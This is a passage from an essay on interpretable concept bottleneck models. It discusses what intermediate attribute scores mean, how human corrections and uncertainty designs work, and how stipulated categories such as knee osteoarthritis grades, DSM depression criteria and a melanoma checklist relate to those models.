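and its slope is (s − q)/(s(1 − s)). The slope is negative when s is below q and positive when s is above it, so the penalty is lowest at s = q. If 60 of the 100 labels are 1, a score of 0.6 costs 0.67 per photograph and a score of 0.9 costs 0.98. An ideally trained score is therefore the share of positive labels among photographs that look the same to the network.

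An instance-level label is one worker's answer about one photograph, so the share of positive labels estimates the share of workers who would say yes. This is the annotator reading. The share of positive labels equals the probability of a yes-or-no fact only if the workers are always right.

The share of yes answers also differs from a degree. In Hampton's threshold model, this share rises faster than similarity in the borderline region. For example, an item with a typicality of 8 out of 10 should get about 95% yes answers, and a network trained on such answers would learn to output a score of about 0.95.

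Class-level labels don't support the annotator reading. A label of 1 means that the bird's species is listed as having a black wing, so a score of 0.6 means that 60% of the birds that look like this one belong to species listed that way. The score therefore reflects uncertainty about the species more than about the wing. If the head clearly shows that the bird is a crow, the ideal score for "black wing" is close to 1, whether the wing is dark brown, hidden or white.

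Real networks only approximate the ideal. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 60% of the cases with a score of 0.6 have the label 1. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) improves calibration by modelling how attributes vary together. On birds, its best version has a calibration error of 1.85, compared with 2.44 for a model with hard scores and 3.25 for a concept embedding model. But calibration is only as meaningful as the labels. With voted labels, a perfectly calibrated score gives the probability that the attribute is on the species' list.

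Joint training weakens even this link, because a score can move away from the label share if that helps to predict the species. Zhang and colleagues warn that joint training can make scores drift from their intended meanings, so they train the two parts of their model one after the other.

### What to enter instead of 0.6

A linear label predictor treats all four readings alike. Suppose that "black wing" has a weight of 2 and that, given the rest of the bird, the model answers "crow" if the wing contributes more than 1. A score of 0.6 contributes 1.2, so the answer is "crow". If the wing is black to degree 0.6, this is a reasonable use of the evidence. But if the wing is hidden and 0.6 is the probability that it is black, there is a 40% chance that it should have contributed 0 and the answer should have been different, and the model's output doesn't show this risk.

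The readings also call for different interventions:

| What 0.6 stands for | What would help | What to enter |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that a hidden wing is black | Another photograph | 1 or 0, once somebody has seen the wing |
| The share of people who would say "black" | More answers, or an agreed standard | The new share, or the answer under that standard |
| How black the wing is | Nothing, if the degree is right | 0.6 |
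| Whatever helps to predict the species | Retraining the model | Nothing that a birder could know |

An ordinary intervention assumes that the score stands for a yes-or-no fact that the person knows. If it stands for something else, a truthful answer can make the model less accurate. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares two models of 25 bird species, using the workers' original labels for each photograph. The first model learned its attributes from those labels, and its accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% when a program replaced every score with the worker's answer. The other model's attributes came from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 44.5% after the same corrections.

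The workers' labels contain mistakes, but they helped the first model, so mistakes alone can't explain the second one's collapse. More likely, the second model's label predictor had learned to use graded similarities, and a worker's yes or no isn't a more accurate measure of similarity. These results come from a single training run, but skin photographs labeled by clinicians showed a milder version of the pattern. Correcting every attribute there raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8% for the model trained on human labels but lowered it from 69.7% to 68.8% for the CLIP-based model.

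### Asking people how sure they are

One way to allow for people's uncertainty is to let them enter soft scores too. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Barker and colleagues, 2023) tested how well bottleneck models work with such scores. Most of its experiments used concept embedding models, which handled uncertain answers better than ordinary bottleneck models.

Collins and colleagues began with the bird dataset's original labels. For each group of attributes, such as wing colour, workers had marked whether they were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. A model needs numbers, so researchers have to assign one to "probably". If "probably" counts as 0.7, "blue wing" gets a score of 0.7 from a worker who said the wing was probably blue, and 0.3 from one who said it probably wasn't. They tried several values and found that the choice could greatly change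 the accuracy of corrected models.

Researchers also had to decide which attributes a worker's doubt applied to. A worker may be certain that a beak isn't rounded but unsure whether to call it dagger-shaped or pointed. "Rounded" should then stay at 0, while the other two might get 0.7 and 0.3. If researchers spread the doubt over the whole group, the corrections work much less well. This is unsurprising, given the scores that result. With 15 possible belly colours and a value of 0.7 for "probably", the chosen colour gets 0.7 and each of the other 14 gets 0.3. The scores add up to 4.9, as if the worker expected the belly to have about five colours.

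To avoid such guesswork, Collins and colleagues collected new labels. They recruited 89 people online, and each judged all 28 groups of attributes for two photographs, which gave 4,984 soft annotations. Participants selected every option they found plausible and dragged a bar to show how probable each one was. The researchers chose difficult photographs, about half of which several trained models had all got wrong. They released the results as a dataset called CUB-S.

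Most participants were fairly well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. The good results overstate people's calibration, because they earned credit for giving zero to rare options such as "purple". On average, participants put small probabilities too low and large ones too high. The most common answers were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bars started. Participants rarely chose "buff", even when it was appropriate. People who judged the same photograph often disagreed, particularly about the shape and pattern of the wing.

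Calibration requires a correct answer to compare scores with. Collins and colleagues used the average of the original labels over all birds of the species, which they say is only an approximation. It penalises anyone who correctly reports white underparts on a black tern, because most black terns in the dataset have black underparts. For a borderline wing, there may be no correct answer to compare with.

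The models performed poorly with these labels. In one experiment, a program that had access to the correct species entered a person's answers one at a time, always choosing the most helpful one left. Accuracy rose quickly, then fell when only unhelpful answers remained. Some answers corrected a wrong prediction, while others made a correct prediction wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Labels averaged over a whole species worked best for both training and corrections, but they also reveal the bird's species.

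Collins and colleagues found similar problems with artificial data. The task was to count the ones in images of ten handwritten digits, all zeros and ones. They blended each digit with an example of the other kind and recorded the proportions in the attribute label, so a label of 0.3 meant a blend of 30% one and 70% zero. The labels for zeros ranged from 0 to δ and those for ones from 1 − δ to 1. They describe this as uncertainty, but the label is closer to a degree, because the whole image is visible and the number measures what is in it.

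Corrections with these labels helped models much less than corrections with labels that were certain, especially when δ was 0.6. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because a third of the labels at δ = 0.6 lie between 0.4 and 0.6, where the original digit is equally likely to be a zero or a one, and the correct count still depends on which it was. Training with a moderate amount of blending made the models more robust, but too much made them worse.

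On chest x-rays, where about 5% of the attribute labels are "uncertain", corrections worked better when Collins and colleagues entered "uncertain" as a soft value above 0 instead of treating it as a no. The models may simply have benefited from having a third label. Collins and colleagues also point out that "uncertain" in that dataset can reflect either a doctor's doubt or a problem in extracting the label from the written report.

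CUB-S has a similar ambiguity. Someone who can't see a bird's back might give 50 to brown and 50 to grey, and so might someone looking at a greyish brown back. The totals suggest that participants weren't all reporting probabilities of a single colour. For eye colour, the bars nearly always added up to about 100, but for the upperparts the totals varied much more, partly because a bird can have several colours there. The original dataset records which parts of each bird are visible, so researchers could use it to separate the hidden backs from the borderline ones.

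### Fallible experts

Researchers have responded to the problem of unreliable answers in several ways, and some still assume that the answers are correct. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) follows what it calls the common assumption that people give the correct value as long as the attribute is visible. This accounts for wings that are hidden, but not for visible wings that are borderline cases of an attribute.

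*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) describes a method that chooses which attribute to ask about by combining the model's uncertainty, the attribute's importance for the class and the supervisor's expected reliability. With a good estimate of reliability, the model would avoid asking birders about a bird's wings when they can't see them.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on learning to defer, in which a selector chooses for each input between the model's answer and a fallible human expert's. This is a sensible way to handle experts who are better at some attributes than others. But the selector is trained to pick whichever tends to be right, and for the dark brown wing that can only mean whichever uses the term as the labels do.

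### A score with a spread

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each attribute two numbers, a probability and an uncertainty. For each attribute, the network learns two anchor points in a space of many dimensions, one for "present" and one for "absent". It turns a photograph into a cloud of possible points in the same space, described by a centre and a spread. For a point at distance d⁺ from the "present" anchor and d⁻ from the "absent" one, the probability that the attribute is present is

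p = σ(a(d⁻ − d⁺))

where a is a positive number that the network learns. The model averages p over points drawn from the cloud, and reports the size of the cloud as its uncertainty. On birds, it identified 71.8% of species, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary bottleneck model and 75.9% for a concept embedding model.

This format could distinguish the two photographs. A small cloud roughly halfway between the anchors could represent a wing that is clearly visible and clearly intermediate, while a large cloud with the same centre could represent a hidden wing.

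But training doesn't encourage that difference. The labels are still zeros and ones, and cross-entropy depends only on the average p. If the labels for a kind of borderline wing are evenly split, a cloud of any size centred midway between the anchors gives the ideal score of 0.5. Kim and colleagues also add a penalty that stops clouds from shrinking to nothing and is lowest when the spread is 1. A tight cloud for a borderline wing therefore incurs a larger penalty than a wide one and predicts the labels no better.

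Kim and colleagues' results fit this. When they blanked out a square in the middle of each photograph, their model's uncertainty rose in more cases than the rival models' did. But it also rose when they shifted the photographs' hues, which hides nothing. In a photograph of a deer without visible horns or spots, the model was very uncertain about both, because its class-level labels marked deer as having them. For buff legs, they show a buff leg near one anchor, a red leg near the other, and two birds with hidden legs as large clouds in between. They don't show the informative case, a visible leg between buff and red.

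Interventions in this model follow the crisp-fact reading. When someone corrects an attribute, the model moves it to one of the two anchors and sets its uncertainty to zero. Accuracy eventually reached 100% in simulated corrections, as expected when the corrections come from the voted lists. A birder looking at the dark brown wing might prefer to enter a point midway between the anchors with zero uncertainty, but Kim and colleagues don't offer that option.

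Models that capture how attributes depend on one another are useful when part of an object is hidden. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of unknown attributes given the known ones, so a birder who sees a black head and tail could better estimate the color of a wing hidden behind a branch. The formula can't help when the wing is in view but its color is borderline.

### Declining to explain

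Another option is to ignore doubtful scores. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, train the concept predictor to predict the class as well as the attributes. If its highest attribute score is above 0.75, the label predictor uses the attributes as usual. Otherwise, the model gives no attributes and returns the class the concept predictor chose directly. They wanted a model that could still learn when many training photographs have no attribute labels.

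Here a score is the probability that a yes-or-no fact is true, and the model either accepts the whole list of attributes or discards it. This makes sense for the datasets used, where each image has exactly one attribute, such as being a 3. It would work poorly for birds, because one confident attribute, such as a hooked beak, would make the model accept the whole list, including a 0.6 for "black wing". Even with a separate threshold for each attribute, the model would abstain equally whether the wing was hidden or dark brown.

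Zhang and colleagues' model compares scores with a template of zeros and ones for each class, and treats the gap between a score and its template value as the uncertainty that the attribute contributes. In their example, the largest contribution comes from an attribute with a score of 0.5 and a template value of 0. If the score were 1, the contribution would be twice as large, even though a score of 1 leaves no uncertainty about whether the attribute is present. The gap measures how badly the attribute fits the class, which helps to spot unusual inputs but does little to explain why a score is in the middle.

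### Separating confusion from disagreement

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) addresses the ambiguity of a middling score. Its example is a restaurant review containing the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might give a 60% probability that this is positive about the service. That may be because it was trained on too few hedged sentences, which more training could fix, or because competent readers would disagree about the sentence, which no amount of data would change.

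Mukherjee and colleagues' model has five small predictors that share one language model. It treats differences among their scores for an attribute as uncertainty in the model. A separate output is trained on human labels to predict how much annotators will disagree. This is the only design here that explicitly adopts the annotator reading and trains for it. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest collecting more data when the model's uncertainty is high, asking a person when the text is ambiguous, and giving no answer when both are true.

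On restaurant reviews, the ambiguity output had a correlation of up to 0.785 with the annotators' labels. The correlation was 0.356 for the best alternative, and it fell to the same value when Mukherjee and colleagues removed the ambiguity output. When they kept the output but trained it without the annotators' labels, the correlation reached at most 0.523. So a model learns what people find ambiguous much better from their labels than from its own uncertainty.

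The 0.785 is less relevant to borderline cases than it seems, because it measures how well the output predicts the share of annotators who chose "unknown" for an aspect of the restaurant. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which introduced these reviews, defines "unknown" as meaning that the text doesn't express the aspect's value. The sentence "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" doesn't mention noise, so all five annotators should agree that the noise level is unknown. As with the hidden wing, the information is missing. The correlation was strongest for noise, which had the most "unknown" labels (about 75%). One of the paper's own examples of high ambiguity is "Been there many times."

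Two other datasets provide a better test because their labels record disagreement about the emotion or hatefulness of a text that everyone can read in full. The correlations there were at most 0.198 and 0.463, but these still beat the best alternatives (0.118 and 0.271), so the method seems to learn something about real disagreement.

Mukherjee and colleagues also report that correcting the most ambiguous attributes of the restaurant reviews raised accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the attributes that confused the model most. This comparison is hard to interpret because they say they replaced the top five attributes, but the reviews have only four. The design also has only one output for human doubt. To distinguish a hidden wing from a borderline one, it would need a second output, trained on whether annotators could see the wing.

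### Defining an attribute with pictures

People learn words like "buff" from samples, and one recent design gives attributes their meaning in the same way. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, have the model learn a set of prototypes. Each prototype is a picture of part of an image, such as a person's hair, with a list of the attributes it shows. To score a new photograph, the model

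1. cuts it into parts;
2. measures how similar each part is to every prototype;
3. converts the similarities into weights that add up to 1;
4. averages the prototypes' attributes using those weights;
5. rounds each result to 0 or 1 and passes it to the label predictor.

An attribute is present if some part of the image looks enough like at least one of the prototypes that have it. The prototypes needn't share any feature, so this is a family resemblance rule for the attribute itself. The model was about as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck model at identifying bird species (63.4% compared with 63.6%), but less accurate at identifying attributes of faces (78.5% compared with 81.3%).

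The pictures are most useful when people apply a word differently. A user can see, for example, which noses the model counts as pointy. Someone who disagrees can relabel a prototype, delete it or add another, which changes how the model applies the word to every future image. Colamonaco and colleagues tested this by training the model on coloured digits with wrong labels. Deleting the faulty prototypes raised attribute accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

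The design is weaker on birds, where the model treats the whole photograph as a single part. A prototype for "black wing" is then a picture of an entire bird, so a new photograph can match it because of the head or the pose. Colamonaco and colleagues round the scores to prevent leakage, but this brings back the hard cut-off, and a wing that is 60% similar to black prototypes can reach the label predictor as black.

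Even before rounding, the weights don't distinguish the two photographs. Suppose there are two prototypes, a black wing and a brown one, and similarities run from −1 to 1. The dark brown wing resembles both, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. The leaves in front of the hidden wing resemble neither, with similarities of 0.1 and −0.3. The conversion into weights uses only the difference between the two similarities, which is 0.4 for each photograph, so both photographs get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

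The original similarities distinguish a wing that looks like both samples from an image that looks like neither, so a model that kept them could show which case applies. In the current design, a user could add a picture of leaves as a third prototype, but would still have to say whether leaves count as a black wing.

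## Categories that do have definitions

Bird species and black wings are hard cases for attribute lists because nobody has specified which attributes decide membership. In medicine, experts have often "normatively defined" the task in terms of standard attributes, as Koh and colleagues put it, which is partly why they thought bottleneck models promising there. Their example is that bone spurs mark osteoarthritis. If an official standard lists the findings that put a knee in grade 3, a model that looks for those findings and applies the standard isn't imposing a rule on the category.

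### Grading knees

Radiologists describe how severe osteoarthritis looks on an x-ray with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957:

| Grade | Bone spurs | Joint space | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | normal | none |
| 1 | possible | doubtful narrowing | none |
| 2 | definite | possible narrowing | none |
| 3 | several, moderate | definite narrowing | some hardened bone, possible deformity |
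| 4 | large | marked narrowing | severely hardened bone, definite deformity |

Koh and colleagues' attributes follow these descriptions closely. Radiologists had scored the knees for 18 findings, and the researchers kept ten, which record bone spurs, hardened bone and joint space narrowing in different parts of the knee. They dropped cysts, calcium deposits and bone wear, which were each absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The ten attributes are ordinal, so a bone spur can be small or large, and each knee has its own labels, whereas the bird models used yes-or-no attributes decided by majority vote.

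The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy here. On a scale from 0 to 3, the bottleneck models had errors of 0.418 to 0.435, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. A bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. When a program replaced two of the ten scores with the radiologists' values, the error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. These results date from 2020, so the comparison between the models matters more today than the errors.

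Even so, the Kellgren-Lawrence grades aren't classical definitions. "Possible narrowing" can't be a necessary condition for grade 2, and a knee with a very narrow joint space but no bone spurs fits none of the descriptions. Words such as "definite" and "marked" also leave borderline cases. Two radiologists graded each knee, and a third also read it if they disagreed about whether it was at least grade 2, the usual threshold for osteoarthritis, or about the direction of change over time. If the third agreed with neither, all three met to reach a consensus. For other disagreements, such as grade 2 against grade 3, the more senior reader's grade stood. This is a sensible way to settle borderline cases, but it relies on authority when the written criteria don't determine the grade.

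The grade is also different from the disease. *Measuring What Matters*, the 2026 paper that compared human and CLIP labels, points out that nobody is sure which attributes best predict knee osteoarthritis from x-rays, and that new findings could change the answer. A list could therefore include every attribute needed for the grade and still miss much of what matters about the disease.

Researchers have rarely tested bottleneck models on tasks like this one. *Measuring What Matters* examined 123 papers since 2020, of which 72 used the bird photographs and only six used the knee x-rays. Skin datasets were more popular, and one of them follows a clinical checklist.

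### Five of nine symptoms

A standard can be explicit without giving a definition. Psychiatrists diagnose major depression with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which lists nine symptoms:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in weight or appetite
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation or slowed movement
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
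8. trouble concentrating
9. recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

To be diagnosed with depression, a patient must have had at least five symptoms from a set list nearly every day for two weeks, including at least one of the two core symptoms, depressed mood and loss of interest. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* applies the bottleneck idea to these criteria by predicting the symptoms first and then estimating depression from them.

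You can count the combinations that qualify:

- There are 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256 ways to have five, six, seven, eight or nine of the nine symptoms.
- In 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 of these, all the symptoms come from the seven that aren't core.
- That leaves 256 − 29 = 227.

No single symptom is necessary for a diagnosis of major depression, not even depressed mood, so *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers* (Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried, 2021) calls the criteria polythetic. They form an m-of-n rule with an extra condition.

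Two people who each have five of nine symptoms must share at least one, and *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems* confirms that they may share only one. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues write that they may share none. Both can be right, because the DSM counts sleeping too little and sleeping too much as the same symptom. Splitting such compound symptoms also increases the number of combinations, to roughly 1,000 according to *Depression sum-scores don't add up*, 10,377 according to Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues, and 16,400 according to *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*. The totals differ because the papers divide the same criteria more or less finely.

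Patients vary less than these totals suggest. One study of 1,566 outpatients found 170 of the 227 combinations. A larger 2024 study, described in National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders*, found 222. The ten most common covered 55.4% of the people with depression, and most of the others were rare.

The usual linear label predictor can't express the DSM's rule, even if it gives core symptoms a different weight from the others. Varying the weights within either group wouldn't help, since the rule treats all the symptoms in a group alike.

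- One core symptom and four others qualify, so a + 4b > t.
- One core symptom and three others don't, so a + 3b ≤ t, which means that b is positive.
- All seven others without a core symptom don't qualify, so 7b ≤ t. Together with the first line, this gives a > 3b.
- Both core symptoms and two others don't qualify, so 2a + 2b ≤ t. Together with the first line, this gives a < 2b.

A single linear unit can't apply the rule that a depression diagnosis requires at least five symptoms, including at least one core symptom. If each core symptom has weight a and each other symptom has weight b, a would have to be both more than 3b and less than 2b, which is impossible when b is positive. Three units can apply the rule if one checks for at least five symptoms, another checks for a core symptom, and the third requires both. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* describes it as routine for studies to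 enrol patients by their total on a depression questionnaire, but a total alone also can't enforce the core-symptom condition.

A label predictor trained on diagnoses might not learn the official rule even if it could express it. In the simulations in *Mental Illness Diagnostic Criteria Can Be Simplified With Higher Symptom Prevalence*, the two core symptoms alone reproduced every diagnosis for some patterns of symptoms, so a model trained on such data could ignore the other seven symptoms and make no mistakes. If the aim is to apply the official rule, writing it into the label predictor is safer than relying on training to recover it.

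### A checklist for skin lesions

Dermatologists have a seven-point checklist for deciding whether a mole or similar lesion might be melanoma. In its original form, three major features (an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and atypical blood vessels) count two points each. Four minor features (irregular streaks, dots and blotches, and signs of regression) count one point each. A lesion with three or more points is suspicious.

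This is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so a linear label predictor can express it exactly. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. A major feature plus any other feature is enough, as are three minor ones. Of the 128 possible patterns, 114 reach three points.

The checklist's cut-off defines "suspicious lesion", a category that helps doctors decide what to do next. It doesn't define melanoma, which a pathologist diagnoses by examining tissue under a microscope, so a melanoma that scores one point is still a melanoma. Derm7pt, the dataset based on the checklist, contains 2,022 images with seven attributes each, but the class to predict is melanoma. A model trained on it therefore uses the attributes as evidence of melanoma, and its best rule may differ from the checklist's.

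Pathologists can't diagnose depression by examining tissue under a microscope, so the DSM's rule is harder to separate from the diagnosis itself. Even so, the rule's cut-off of five symptoms can still be questioned, and *Boundaries of Major Depression* (1998) tested it with twins. People with four or fewer symptoms also had a higher risk of later episodes, and so did their twins. The study found little support for a threshold at five and concluded that major depression may be a "diagnostic convention" imposed on a continuum.

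### Drawing a boundary for a purpose

A convention can still be useful. In section 69 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein suggests that we would explain what a game is by describing some games and adding that these "and similar things" are called games. We can't give the boundary of "game" because nobody has drawn one, he says, but we can draw one "for a special purpose". People could measure a field in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimetres, and they need the fixed length only for some purposes.

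One purpose of the DSM's definitions was to help psychiatrists agree on diagnoses. Tobias Spiller, who co-led the 2024 study of symptom combinations, says the core idea of the approach introduced in 1980 was to make diagnosis more reliable, the Association of American Universities reports. Two psychiatrists who count the same symptoms and apply the same cut-off should agree more often than two who rely on their own idea of depression.

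In *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, Fried (2026) contrasts mental disorders with hydrogen. An atom is hydrogen if and only if it has one proton, so chemists could discover hydrogen's definition. Symptoms of mental disorders form looser clusters, because one symptom often makes another more likely, as when sleepless nights lead to poor concentration. These clusters overlap, so somebody has to impose the boundaries. Fried doubts that one set of boundaries will suit clinicians, researchers and policymakers equally well.

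The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022), in *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, list his four requirements: the new concept should be similar to the old one, but more exact, more fruitful and simpler. In Carnap's example, zoologists replaced the everyday category of fish, meaning animals that live in water, with a narrower one that excludes whales, because they could say much more that was true of all its members.

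The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject, because someone who wants to understand an ordinary concept learns little from a substitute. This is a good objection to anyone who offers the DSM's rule as an account of what people mean by "depressed", but a weaker one to a hospital that needs a consistent rule for treatment.

In section 77, Wittgenstein imagines someone trying to draw a sharp picture that matches a blurred one. If the blurred picture shows a red rectangle, several sharp rectangles would do. But if the colours merge without any outline, a circle or a heart would be just as right. He thinks anyone looking for definitions in ethics or aesthetics is in this second position. The same problem arises in some papers where bottleneck models predict how attractive a face is from attributes such as those in CelebA. A model can impose a boundary on "attractive",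 but there is little reason to prefer one boundary to another.

### What a stipulated category requires

If a bottleneck model is an explication, its builders are proposing a category, so they don't have to show that everybody already uses it. But they have to say what the category is for, because nobody can judge whether its boundary is useful without knowing its purpose. According to *Measuring What Matters*, several popular datasets, including the bird dataset, have no well-defined use for corrected attributes.

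The builders should also declare their cut-offs. Anyone can read that the DSM requires five symptoms and argue that it should require four. A trained label predictor has boundaries too, but they result from thousands of weights that nobody chose individually. Publishing the weights would disclose the boundaries without explaining why they are in the right place.

Finally, there should be a way to revise the category. The DSM recognises depression with "mixed features" if a patient also has at least three symptoms of mania from a list, but studies have generally found few such patients. In *How Many Criteria Should Be Required to Define the DSM-5 Mixed Features*, Zimmerman and Mackin (2026) examined what happens if the threshold drops to two. They could change one number and compare the results, whereas retraining a bottleneck model on new labels may move many boundaries at once.

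Stipulating a category's definition doesn't make a false attribute label true. Psychiatrists can decide how many symptoms count as depression, but not whether a patient is sleeping. Similarly, the builders of a bird model could decide to use "crow" only for birds with black wings, but labeling a white wing as black would still be an error. Leakage is also still a problem, because if the attribute scores carry extra information about the class, the model isn't applying the rule that its builders declared.

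People may also forget that they drew the boundary themselves. *The Phenomenology of Major Depression* warns that psychiatrists have come to treat the DSM criteria as everything worth knowing about a disorder, and that this has impoverished research and teaching. A patient with four symptoms falls below the cut-off but may still need help.

### Tasks with a known rule

On real data, researchers can rarely tell whether a bottleneck model fails because its list of concepts is wrong, its labels are wrong or its network is weak. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using two artificial tasks whose rules are known.

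One task is to check whether completed Sudoku boards are valid, and "valid" has a classical definition. Each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. These 27 conditions are each necessary and together sufficient, and the model uses them as its attributes. When the models had to be 99% accurate on the boards they classified and could leave the rest to a person, an ordinary bottleneck model classified 79.8% of the boards, while an ordinary network classified only 2.6%.

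A known definition also protects against incorrect class labels. When the researchers flipped 30% of the training labels, a model with the Sudoku rule written into its label predictor lost no accuracy. A model that had to learn the rule lost about five points, and a network without attributes lost about 20.

Under a strict definition, a single wrongly predicted attribute is enough to reject a valid board. If each attribute has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the model rejects 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards. At 2%, it rejects 42%. An m-of-n rule would tolerate some of these errors, but it would be the wrong rule for Sudoku because a valid board must have all 27 attributes.

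Even here, correct answers don't show which definition a model uses. If the three blocks in the top three rows of a Sudoku board are valid, each digit occurs three times in those rows. If two of the rows are also valid, the third must be too. Similar reasoning applies to every row, column and block, so no board breaks exactly one of the 27 conditions. Given correct attribute scores, a label predictor could leave out any one condition and still classify every board correctly.

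The other task is to sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. The researchers gave each robot a score:

- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears;
- 8 points for pointed feet;
- minus 3 for knees and minus 2 for elbows;
- minus 16.5 for every robot.

The probability that a robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score). No attribute is necessary, since a robot with flat feet can still score up to 13.5. A robot with pointed feet, two of the 6-point features, knees and no elbows scores 8 + 12 − 3 − 16.5 = 0.5, so it has an 89% chance of being a Glorp. Only 8% of robots score this close to zero, and a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time. "Glorp" is therefore a fully specified family resemblance category with a slightly uncertain boundary.

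The researchers compared two attribute lists. One came from the true rule but left out elbows. The other, a list that annotators might write after seeing the training pictures, replaced "pointed feet" with the six foot shapes in those pictures, three pointed and three flat. The test pictures included four more shapes. An ordinary network was right 88% of the time.

| Attribute list | Before corrections | After correcting every attribute | Corrected, familiar feet | Corrected, new feet |
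|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 93% | 91% |
| From the training pictures | 77.6% | 85.7% | 92% | 77% |

For a robot with a new foot shape, the correct value of all six foot attributes is "no", so correcting them can't give the model the information that the robot's feet are pointed. The annotators' list fits every foot in the training pictures but doesn't help with a new shape, which is also the fault of the long "or" statement that Wittgenstein dismissed as playing with words. Three more flexible designs, including concept embedding models, could in principle have passed on the missing information from the picture, but none of them beat the ordinary network with this list either.

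The corrections in the table were all accurate, but an expert who makes mistakes can raise accuracy more by correcting fewer attributes. With the true rule's list, a simulated expert who was right about each attribute 80% of the time raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one attribute per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting all of them.

The researchers also tested the effect of building a mistaken belief into the rule. Knees count against being a Glorp, but they occur in both types, and the model detected them no better than chance in these small pictures. A designer might reasonably require that knees never count against being a Glorp, and under that restriction training set their weight to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the model no longer used its unreliable knee score. But correcting every attribute now added only one or two points instead of about eight.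 Accuracy in training fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, so the restriction would have passed a routine check. The researchers knew it was a mistake because they had written the rule themselves.
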